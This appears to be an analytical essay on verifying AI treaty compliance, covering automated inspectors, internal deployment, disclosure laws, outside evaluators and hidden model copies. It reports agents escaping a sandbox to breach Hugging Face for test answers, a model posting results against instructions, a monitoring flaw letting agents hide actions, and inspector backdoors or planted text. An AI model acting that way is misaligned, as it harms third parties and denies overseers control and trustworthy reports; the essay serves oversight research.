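The experiments extracted private information but did not test whether a verdict could be changed. A room that can release only totals would block most such leaks, but it would not prevent planted text from causing the inspector to label an attack as permitted. The inspecting party could test for this by adding records whose correct labels it knows, including some with planted instructions. It could also label any record that contains instructions to a reader as "cannot tell", but security customers who study prompt injection would then trigger many false alarms.

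### Distrust of the inspector's maker

In the pilot, Claude judged conversations with Claude. A foreign government would hardly accept a developer's own model as the judge of the developer's compliance, and the developer would be equally wary of a model from the government. Whoever trains a model can teach it to overlook records that contain a secret phrase, and testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to include it in ordinary tests.

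*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complex properties without revealing the underlying data, but says this depends on favourable developments in AI. Until then, each side could bring its own model into the room to read the same records, and both sides would accept a finding if the models agreed.

Disagreements between the models would need a separate procedure, because otherwise either side could block a finding by supplying a model that always disputes it. If the models disagreed on 1% of 10,000 records a day, there would be 100 disputes a day. People cleared by both sides could settle some of them, but they would have to read the confidential text that the automated inspector was supposed to keep from them. Some disputes would be political, and better training would not make the models agree.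 For example, one state may regard probing a foreign network for weaknesses as defence, while the other regards it as preparation for an attack.

### Content that cannot be read

All these methods need text, and published studies leave out much of it. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users on business plans, deleted conversations, people who had opted out of sharing data for training, and banned accounts. Excluding banned accounts probably removed many users who had broken the rules. Anthropic's pilot left out business customers and everyone who uses Claude through the API. Neither study therefore covers customers like the invented site's 5,000 organisations.

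Zero Data Retention creates a larger gap because it leaves no text to examine later. Anthropic also excludes trusted organisations with such agreements from its Clio safety investigations. A developer could classify each request as it arrives and keep only the label. The inspector could count the labels but could not check them by reading or replaying the conversations. Alternatively, the customer could keep an encrypted copy of the conversations and open it in the sealed room when challenged. The boundary fingerprint would show whether the customer had altered the text, but not why a customer had failed to produce it.

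Encrypted or confidential inference keeps the text from the developer as well. With Confidential Computing, the program that decrypts each request could also run a misuse classifier and release a label with each answer. The parties would have to agree on the classifier before the service started, and an inspector who later suspected a mistake would have no text to check.

No government is likely to let a rival's inspector read classified requests, even through an AI system. A treaty could exempt these requests and check only their volume, but it would need to cap that volume firmly, because the developer could otherwise label any forbidden work as classified. For scale, NATO's reported peak of 10 billion tokens a day would be about 0.05% of the invented site's ceiling, even if all of them were output tokens.

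Users can also split a task so that no single part looks suspicious. Someone might ask one provider's model about a company's software, another provider's about a known flaw in it, and a third's about writing a program. An inspector with one provider's logs would see only one part of the task. Reading whole accounts helps if the parts stay with one provider, and linking accounts helps if they are spread across several, but both methods require the inspector to examine far more innocent text.

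### The privacy case and narrower designs

In the example of a billion conversations, a search for 10,000 prohibited ones would also inspect 999,990,000 permitted ones. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find a system like Clio invasive. They also acknowledge that others could misuse such tools against civil liberties. A small change to the list of categories could make an inspector built to find cyberattacks look for political dissent. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification without restraint could centralise information and power.

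One reply is to protect privacy mathematically. Annamalai and colleagues contrast Clio with URANIA, which offers formal privacy guarantees. The best-known such guarantee, differential privacy, limits how much one person's data can change the result. In its strictest form, adding one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy.

The same limit prevents the system from detecting rare misuse. If ε is 1, a system with a 1% chance of raising an alarm on a day with no prohibited conversations has at most about a 2.7% chance on a day with one. Differential privacy is therefore suitable for measuring common uses but almost useless for finding a single attack.

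Other designs restrict which conversations an inspector can read. The developer could screen all traffic with its own classifiers, as it already does, and the inspector could check only a sample of flagged and unflagged records. Content inspection could apply only to restricted models or to accounts with unusually many flags. Changing the categories could require both parties' consent and public notice.

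These restrictions would be easiest to justify for a service like the invented site. Its customers are organisations that could agree to inspection in their contracts, and each has declared a purpose that an inspector could compare with its requests. Public users of a general chatbot declare no purpose, so an inspector could only check whether their conversations fall into a short list of prohibited categories.

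## Incident reports and disclosures: use inside the developer

A developer's own staff and agents don't sign a customer contract or declare a purpose that an inspector could compare with their requests. Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that internal use also differs from customer use in how the company sets up the model, who can change it and what it works on.

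Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but for research they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also read the company's private code, write experimental code and start training runs. Customers reach a public model through the gateway, while staff may be able to change the model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools.

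Agents can also start other agents, which makes even an accurate log harder to interpret. If a researcher starts one agent, which starts ten more, and each of those starts another ten, 111 agents are running and only one of them got its task from a person. An inspector can trace all 111 back to the researcher only if the log records who or what started each agent.

Internal models also tend to change more often. Customers need stable versions to build products on, but staff can train an internal model a little further on the company's code every day, or split it into several variants. If the developer made a hash commitment only to the weights that passed its safety tests, replays of later internal work could fail even though nobody had falsified a record.

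Outsiders learn about a public model from users' complaints, researchers' tests and press reports, whether or not the developer cooperates. Internal use produces none of these signals, and no invoices that could be used to check its volume. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for the systems' whole working lives. By late 2026 Anthropic was using several unreleased models to speed up its own research. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the company had finished training three of them between July and October.

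### Figures for the scale of internal use

Developers publish few figures on internal use, and those figures are unaudited. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports one from July 2026. The share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold over six months.

The figure is hard to interpret without the starting share, which could have been anything up to 1%, since no share can exceed 100%. At the invented site with 200,000 chips, a hundredfold rise could mean growth from 2 chips to 200, or from 1,000 to 100,000. The growth rate is more informative. If it was steady, the share doubled about every four weeks, so an inspector's measurement would be out of date within a month.

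Anthropic said in June that Claude writes more than 80% of its internal code. In January, Kwon and Casper cited a figure of about 90% from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both could be right if one figure covers all the code that staff and agents write and the other covers only the code that the company keeps. An inspector would need to know which code each figure covers before comparing it with anything.

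METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to an outside check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training, computing and the performance of unreleased models. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Both estimates are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

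This is evidence that internal use matters, but it doesn't measure the amount of use. A company could double its pace with a few well-placed agents, or run a million that achieve little.

Staff estimates can't replace records. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual speedups don't carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, citing the small sample and how the company framed the questions.

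### Two incidents in July 2026

Incidents show which records existed and who looked at them. That makes them better evidence of whether a company knows what its internal models are doing than figures on scale, which don't measure this.

OpenAI disclosed two incidents on consecutive days in July. The first involved an unreleased model that had made headlines in May for its mathematics. OpenAI had told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model accessed the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Transformer reports that OpenAI then recorded instances of misbehaviour, withdrew the model, and later put it back into internal use with better safeguards. OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

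A device at the data-centre boundary could have fingerprinted the posted results as they left, if the traffic passed through it. The fingerprint would not have raised an alarm, though, because it covers the text but not the destination. An automated inspector that compared the agent's actions with its instructions would have had a better chance of catching the violation, because the instructions forbade exactly what the agent did.

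The second incident began with a test of hacking ability. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, together with a more capable unreleased model, left OpenAI's isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The database held answers to the test. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

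The delay did not come from a lack of records. In a short investigation of the break-in, published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

An inspector who knew about this test and read the full records of five of its agents, chosen at random, would have had a 99% chance of including at least one participant. An inspector who didn't know about it might have sampled from all the company's agents instead. If the company had run a million others that week, participants would have made up only 0.07% of the total, and a random sample of five would almost certainly have missed them. An inspector who examined only customers' usage logs would have found nothing, because no customer was involved. A power meter would probably not have helped either, since the permitted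 test and the break-in were both inference.

The investigation is also one of the few real trials of using AI systems to read confidential logs. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers had six days on site. Reading 70,000 messages at one minute each would take one person about 146 eight-hour days, and the three had 18 days between them. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, added that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

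That is a poor result for anyone hoping to rely on an automated inspector soon. The task was harder than most inspections because the agents had to explain how hundreds of other agents had worked together, whereas a treaty inspector might only have to sort records into agreed categories. But a break-in by many cooperating agents is one of the things an inspector would most want to catch.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a wave of similar admissions followed, including one of a break-in at an Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet. If the state's list becomes public, an inspector could compare it with OpenAI's internal records to see how many of the incidents the company had noticed by itself, and when.

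The known cases are probably not typical of all internal misuse. Hugging Face had its own logs and a reason to complain, and anyone could see the page on GitHub. Transformer describes misuse that would be harder to detect, in which an internal model changes a few numbers in an experiment or hides an inconvenient result. No outsider would have a record of that, and the researchers might mistake it for an ordinary error.

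### Actions that the monitor did not record

Inspecting logs can only reveal activity that was logged. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

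A gap of that size would hardly affect the usual statistics. If a company's agents took 10 million actions a day and 300 went unmonitored, coverage would still be 99.997%. That figure would be reassuring only if the gaps were random, because an agent that can choose which actions to hide will hide the ones reviewers most need to see.

The two researchers also found a possible way for agents running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to get around restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. If the log recorded only the account, an agent's actions could be mistaken for those of the employee who started it.

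An inspector could look for such gaps by comparing the monitor's records with those of the systems that agents act on. If the code store shows 5,000 changes from agent accounts and the monitor shows 4,990, the ten missing changes need an explanation. The comparison works best when different people administer the two systems, since a single administrator could alter both sets of records.

OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, without the right to say what OpenAI had removed from it.

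On-site testing of this kind goes further than earlier arrangements. METR used a questionnaire for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received updated answers from OpenAI and remote access to the model and its unedited reasoning. Answers to a questionnaire can show how a company believes its monitoring works, but they could not have revealed a flaw the company didn't know about.

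### What the law requires developers to disclose

Kwon and Casper compare the main laws on frontier AI as they stood in January 2026. For the EU, they include a code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, including a review before "extensive" internal use | Yes, in nearly the same words, for models with a link to New York | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its "own use" |
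| Routine reports to the authorities | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | A general safety framework, and a detailed report once a model is on the market |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Throughout the model's life |
| Who decides whether a change to the model matters? | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer |

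Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report concerns. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has no such protection. It does require large developers to register with the state, so regulators know whom to ask.

The state laws require a developer to review its safety measures before it uses a model extensively inside the company, but neither defines "extensively", which could refer to hours, staff numbers, computing power or how much the company relies on the results. The quarterly summaries cover the risks of internal use, so a developer could file one without stating how many tokens its agents wrote. Three months is also a long gap between summaries, because at the rate implied by OpenAI's hundredfold figure, the share of computing that goes into internal coding would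 grow tenfold in that time.

Article 3(11) of the EU AI Act counts supply "for own use" as putting a system into service, which suggests that the Act covers internal deployment in the EU. Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify. They also cite Recital 97, an explanatory passage, under which a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

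If that reading is right, a developer should have to provide the same kind of detailed report for an internal model that the code requires for models on the market. Yet Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the general framework for systems that stay inside the company. Until a regulator or court settles the point, a developer could defend either providing the detailed report or leaving it out.

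None of these laws gives the authorities an independent way to check what a developer reports. In California the summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to Transformer, a single adviser there reviews them and cannot compel changes. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but companies opposed it and legislators dropped the requirement. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but these will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan.

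Incident reports cover failures but leave out the normal activity that a regulator could use as a baseline for recognising the next failure. The laws also define reportable incidents narrowly. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, concluded that even the Hugging Face breach would apparently not qualify under the California, New York or Illinois laws.

Stricter wording would have drawbacks. Staff often test a model by using it for real work, so a broad definition of internal deployment could require paperwork for every experiment, while a narrow one would let a company call its daily operations research. Kwon and Casper regard this as a real difficulty of the subject, and more careful drafting would solve only part of it. A legal ceiling in chip-hours would be easier to enforce, because the developer would have to declare internal use in a unit that an inspector could compare with scheduler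 records and electricity meters.

### Outside evaluators with access to internal systems

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access". Later that month, several AI companies signed a document at the White House that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

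OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. Their terms differ a good deal (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026, quoting announcements; Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*; Infobae, *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos*, 2026). In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved part-way through training.

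| Assessor | Question | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models secretly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour | OpenAI agrees the models, periods and questions, and selects the staff they may talk to |
| METR | Did OpenAI miss dangerous behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, and do its monitors work? | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers one run, and the monitor test was still under discussion |
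| Transluce | Are OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour good enough? | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | No published results on models that exist only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results.

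Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can approve the members of several teams and sets different terms for each.

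OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. AI companies have a commercial reason for caution, since they fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. It seems fair to conclude, as Mowshowitz does, that the partners are credible and the work is valuable, but that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment.

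Access to ordinary conversations with staff is particularly important for checking internal use. An assessor who sees only the models on an agreed list can't discover that the list is incomplete. An employee who mentions an unfamiliar model in passing would provide a clue, but Apollo's rules make it difficult to follow up. If someone who isn't an approved contact gets in touch with Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

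Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce will likewise report which requests for access OpenAI declined. A list of refusals is useful evidence because an inspector can use it to decide which records to ask for next.

The four assignments concern how models behave and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them. None involves counting internal use or checking that OpenAI has declared all of it. Apollo's assignment comes closest, because one of the four claims Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The claim covers everything the models did, but Apollo has to agree with OpenAI on which models and periods its evidence comes from. If Apollo finds no attempts, that would support the claim only for those models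 and periods.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models has a similar effect, because its public report will leave out the models that nobody else can test. The unedited version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gives some protection against OpenAI's managers ignoring a bad result, but it doesn't help a foreign inspector.

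METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what deeper access can achieve. The evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A private version of the report and other unpublished data helped them reach that view.

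The public can't check METR's reasoning about the speed-up, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. He also said the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had pledged.

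Apollo Research argues for this kind of arrangement because a third party can examine sensitive material and report only the conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible. An automated inspector would do the same job as a human evaluator. Either way, outsiders have to trust the person or machine that read the evidence. Two states could at least agree on a machine's instructions beforehand and test it on records with known answers. The advantage of METR's evaluators is that they can notice and pursue something nobody thought to ask about.

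### "We do not use this model to develop its successor"

A treaty to slow AI development might ask developers to make this promise. Amodei could not make it for Anthropic, since he has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". An inspector checking a company that did make it could start with three kinds of internal record.

The first is the code repository, which stores a company's programs and a history of every change, usually with its author, time and reviewer. If a model wrote 80% of the changes to the successor's training code, a random sample of five changes would include at least one by the model more than 99.9% of the time. A false promise on that scale would be easy to expose, as long as the company recorded authorship honestly. Supporting a true promise takes a larger sample. By the 3/n rule, finding no sign of the model in 300 randomly chosen changes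 would put its share below about 1%.

The author's name is unreliable evidence of who wrote the code, because a researcher can ask the model for code, copy the answer and save it under his own name. To detect this, an automated inspector in the sealed room could search the logs of internal requests for passages that match the repository, and release the number of matches without revealing any code. Rewriting the code by hand would defeat a simple search. Deleting the conversation would also defeat it, unless the developer had committed to its logs beforehand.

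The cluster's scheduler should show which jobs loaded the current model and which trained its successor. If the current model ran on the same cluster throughout the successor's training and no customer was using it, the inspector would have good reason to ask what it was doing. Network taps between groups of chips could show whether data passed from one job to the other.

Agent records can show that an agent designed an experiment, started a training run or chose between two results. They need to identify whoever started each agent, because otherwise a training run launched by the last of 111 agents appears unrelated to the researcher who started the first.

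Even with complete records, the parties could disagree about what counts as development:

| What the current model does | Where it would show | Why the case is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code for the successor's training | Repository and agent records | The same code may also run the company's products |
| Writes or marks training examples | Training data and scheduler entries | It shapes the successor directly, but no researcher may be involved |
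| Tests the successor for dangerous behaviour | Evaluation logs | A safety measure whose results also guide the next changes |
| Summarises papers for a researcher | Logs of internal conversations | Each answer matters little, but thousands may matter a lot |

A ban on everything in the table would stop useful safety tests and would be almost impossible to enforce for the last row. A ban on only the research AI does without human direction would be easier to defend but would miss most current use. People at Anthropic told METR that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant, yet METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. A company could comply with the narrower ban by keeping people in charge of every project and still develop its models at nearly twice the old pace.

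Even the word "successor" is ambiguous. Anthropic finished training three internal models in about four months. If the first helped build the third, a developer could say that the third was not the first's successor because another model came between them. The promise would need to cover every later model and variants of the original.

More limited promises would be easier to check. A developer could declare that no agent may start a training run above a certain size without approval from a named person. An inspector can then match the scheduler's list of runs against the approval system's list of approvals. Or the developer could declare that the model has no permission to change the successor's code. An inspector can read the permissions on any given day, although the flaw that METR and Redwood found in Codex shows that an agent may be able to do more than its permissions suggest.

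Staff could also technically keep either promise by using the public version of the model through personal accounts. The gateway would treat them as ordinary customers, and the model's answers could end up in the successor's code without appearing in the records of internal use.

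## Inspections, staff reports and intelligence: copies run outside the declared sites

A second copy of the model running in another building leaves no record at the gateway, unlike staff use of the public model through personal accounts. Gateways, boundary devices and power sensors cover only the places where they are installed. Every log at the invented site could therefore be complete and accurate while the same weights served other users fifty kilometres away.

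*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets two conditions for monitoring a model's use. The inspector has to know about every running copy, and every known copy has to be under the agreed monitoring. Replay, token counts and content checks help with the second condition but don't help the inspector find unknown copies.

### Five places a copy can run

A model is easy to carry. Baker and colleagues price a two-terabyte drive at $90, and a one-terabyte model would fill half of it. Copies outside the declared sites differ in who knows about them and in what they do to the developer's claims:

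| Where the copy runs | Who knows about it | Effect on the developer's claims |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own undeclared data centre | A few managers and engineers | Claims about access, purpose and volume may all be false |
| A partner company or government agency that received the weights | The recipient and some of the developer's staff | The developer may not know how the recipient uses the model |
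| A customer's own servers, perhaps on a classified network | The customer and the developer | The claims can be true, but the inspector may not see the logs |
| A thief's servers | Perhaps only the thief | The claim about access is false without the developer's knowledge |
| Anywhere, after an open release | Nobody knows of all the copies | A claim about who can use the model has no meaning |

Harack and colleagues conclude that agreements to share AI resources depend mainly on whether the receiving state can show that it will not misuse or pass on what it gets. A developer that gave its model's weights to an agency could describe the contract to an inspector but could not vouch for what happened to the weights afterwards.

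A classified installation is easier to deal with if the developer declares it. The inspector could learn where it is and how many chips it has without entering or reading anything. As a precedent, Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The number of chips limits how much the installation can write. At the invented site's rate, 500 chips could write no more than about 86 billion tokens a day.

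A thief may steal a model's weights by copying the files from a server, bribing an employee, or smuggling them out in the model's own answers. The developer can't switch off a stolen copy the way it can close a stolen account.

Llama 3.1 is openly released, so anyone who has downloaded it can run it without an account at Meta. An inspector could still check what Meta does with its own copies, but no one could keep or verify a promise that nobody in a certain country uses the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that small models already run on laptops, so monitoring their use could mean monitoring people's personal computers.

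### What 100 chips can do

A group of 100 chips would be equal to 0.05% of the number at the invented site. At the site's assumed rate of 2,000 tokens a second per chip, they would generate about 17 billion tokens a day, more than four times an average customer's share.

The 100 chips would cost about $3 million, based on the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues quote for one Nvidia H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, so 100 would need about 120 kilowatts, roughly as much as 110 American homes. They would fit in a few server racks in an existing building.

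A user may not need even 100 chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of them, or two standard eight-chip servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each had continuously written one token every 30 milliseconds, they would have produced about 23,000 tokens a second in total. At the assumed rate, that would take 12 chips, plus any needed to process what the agents read.

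Baker and colleagues set out to check only large-scale computing. Even if their threshold is read as low as 2,000 chips running for two months, 100 chips would need more than three years to do as much work. In that time, the 100 chips would generate about 21 trillion tokens, roughly what the invented site may generate in a day.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think only the first two might work for small deployments. Sensors are too imprecise to detect a small deployment, and too few people take part in one for the last three layers to be reliable. Chip security features and network taps could help keep a model's weights encrypted so that only approved chips can decrypt them, but encryption cannot protect a copy that somebody made before the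 weights were encrypted.

### Counting chips and visiting sites

Chips are harder to hide than files, so most proposals for finding undeclared computing start with an inventory of chips. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, using cameras and hard-to-fake serial numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of factories essential to AI chips at fewer than 20. It favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for such a cluster.

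An inventory can expose a small diversion from a known site. If 100 of the invented site's 200,000 chips were missing, inspectors who picked 6,000 chips at random from the inventory and looked for them would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. A cheat would do better to divert chips through repairs. If each of the site's roughly 96 failures a day led to a replacement, and one of the discarded chips each day still worked, a cheat could collect 100 working chips in just over three months. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the destruction of old chips as well as the arrival of new ones.

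Chips sold before the counting began are a larger gap. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Tracing 99.99% of them would leave about 400 untraced, enough for four installations of 100 chips each.

MIRI's *Summary* of the *Mechanisms* paper suggests inspections like those under START, the American-Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, and says such visits could begin almost immediately. New START, the last of these treaties, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year to check the other's missiles and warheads. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. AI chips are also easier to hide than missiles, because one person can carry a chip, while a missile needs a silo, a submarine or a large vehicle.

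Inspectors who visit only declared sites may miss a violation entirely. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the research centre where the IAEA made its checks. Saddam Hussein later obstructed UN inspectors. Harack and colleagues attribute this to his fear that foreign powers would use what inspectors learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

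Baker and colleagues note that an inspector may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear inspections. This rule is sensible because a state could otherwise hide a violation by refusing entry. But Iraq feared for its regime's security, which gave it a reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not it was hiding anything banned. An intelligence agency would have similar reasons to refuse a search of its offices for two servers.

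Guarding the weights could make some of these searches unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes keeping a model in a few closely watched data centres as the most promising approach, because a device at the boundary could detect a terabyte of data leaving. The security measures would have to stop the developer's own staff as well as outsiders, and the paper warns that security strong enough to resist the most capable states could take many years to build.

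The paper also mentions a more speculative design that keeps one small part of the model's calculation in a monitored centre, so that copies elsewhere cannot work without it. This design would fail if somebody could reproduce the missing part. Neither approach could show that nobody had taken a complete copy earlier. Harack and colleagues list proving that something did not happen among the basic difficulties of verification.

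### Staff who report a violation

Running a copy outside the declared sites needs people to install the servers, copy the weights and use the model. Baker and colleagues propose requiring developers to send relevant staff on regular visits to a building the inspector controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the developer could not tell from its length who had reported something. Employees could use a computer there to read the parts of the declaration about their own work and say whether those parts were true, without showing the inspector the text.

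Money and protection might encourage staff to report undeclared copies. The SEC, the American securities regulator, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, according to Baker and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes guaranteeing them asylum. Rewards could attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when other evidence confirmed the report.

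The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know. If each has a 1% chance of reporting the violation in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The two larger groups in this table come from the list of GPT-4's contributors, as Baker and colleagues counted it:

| People who know | Chance of at least one report in a year |
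|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 85 (core contributors to GPT-4) | 57% |
| 287 (all listed contributors) | 94% |

Running a finished model takes far fewer people than building one, and ten could probably manage 100 chips. The 1% figure is also invented and may be much too high for a determined state. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention banning such weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, but the first senior insider to describe it to the West, the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, defected only in 1989.

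If 30,000 people kept that secret for fifteen years, one such report is one per 450,000 person-years of work. At that rate, even 287 people would have less than a 0.1% chance of producing a report in a year. The comparison is somewhat too pessimistic, because many of the staff probably did not know what their work was for, and those who did had no safe way to tell a foreigner. Regular visits to an inspector would help staff who know what their work is for to report it safely, but would not help those who don't know.

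*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues agree that the programmes are simple to set up but call their effectiveness unclear. Choosing whom to invite to report is a further problem for copies outside the developer's sites. The people who run a government agency's copy work for the agency, and those who help a thief run a stolen copy may not work for any organisation the programme covers.

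Automation could make the problem worse, because AI agents may replace potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest training the agents to report violations themselves. A cheat could have that training removed, but whoever removed it would know about the violation.

### Interviews

Interviews can expose people who do not intend to report anything. An inspector might ask several technicians separately how many broken chips left the building last month, then compare their answers with each other and with the disposal records. Baker and colleagues think people who agree to lie may struggle to do so convincingly. They would restrict interviews to agreed subjects to protect trade secrets, and they advise against developing better lie detectors because these could be abused.

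In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, even outside the country. The first scientists they asked would speak only with an Iraqi official present. Several governments rejected Iraq's denial that it still had banned weapons, but the denial later turned out to be largely true. Fear can therefore make an honest denial hard to tell from a rehearsed one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends neutral places and guarantees of safety for interviews, but a scientist whose family remains in the country may still not feel safe.

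### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the inspected state's permission. Baker and colleagues report that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries with weaker services could rely on a stronger service that had its own reasons to catch the violator.

Intelligence has also been seriously wrong. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of intelligence that it had chemical and biological weapons, but the search afterwards found no stockpiles. Other states often cannot check such a claim in advance, because publishing the evidence may expose its source.

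Harack and colleagues think that intelligence can show the broad shape of a state's AI effort, such as its investment in chips and power, but can't reliably show the details of what the chips compute. A hundred chips in an existing building would hardly change that broad shape. One of the ten people who run them could tell an intelligence agency everything, but intelligence would then depend on the loyalty of the same few people as the whistleblower programme.

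### Recognising a model by its answers

Text from a hidden copy may turn up in a leaked document, malware or a chatbot of unknown origin. In model fingerprinting, which is unrelated to hashing network traffic, researchers try to identify a model from patterns in its answers. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to find services that sold one model under another's name.

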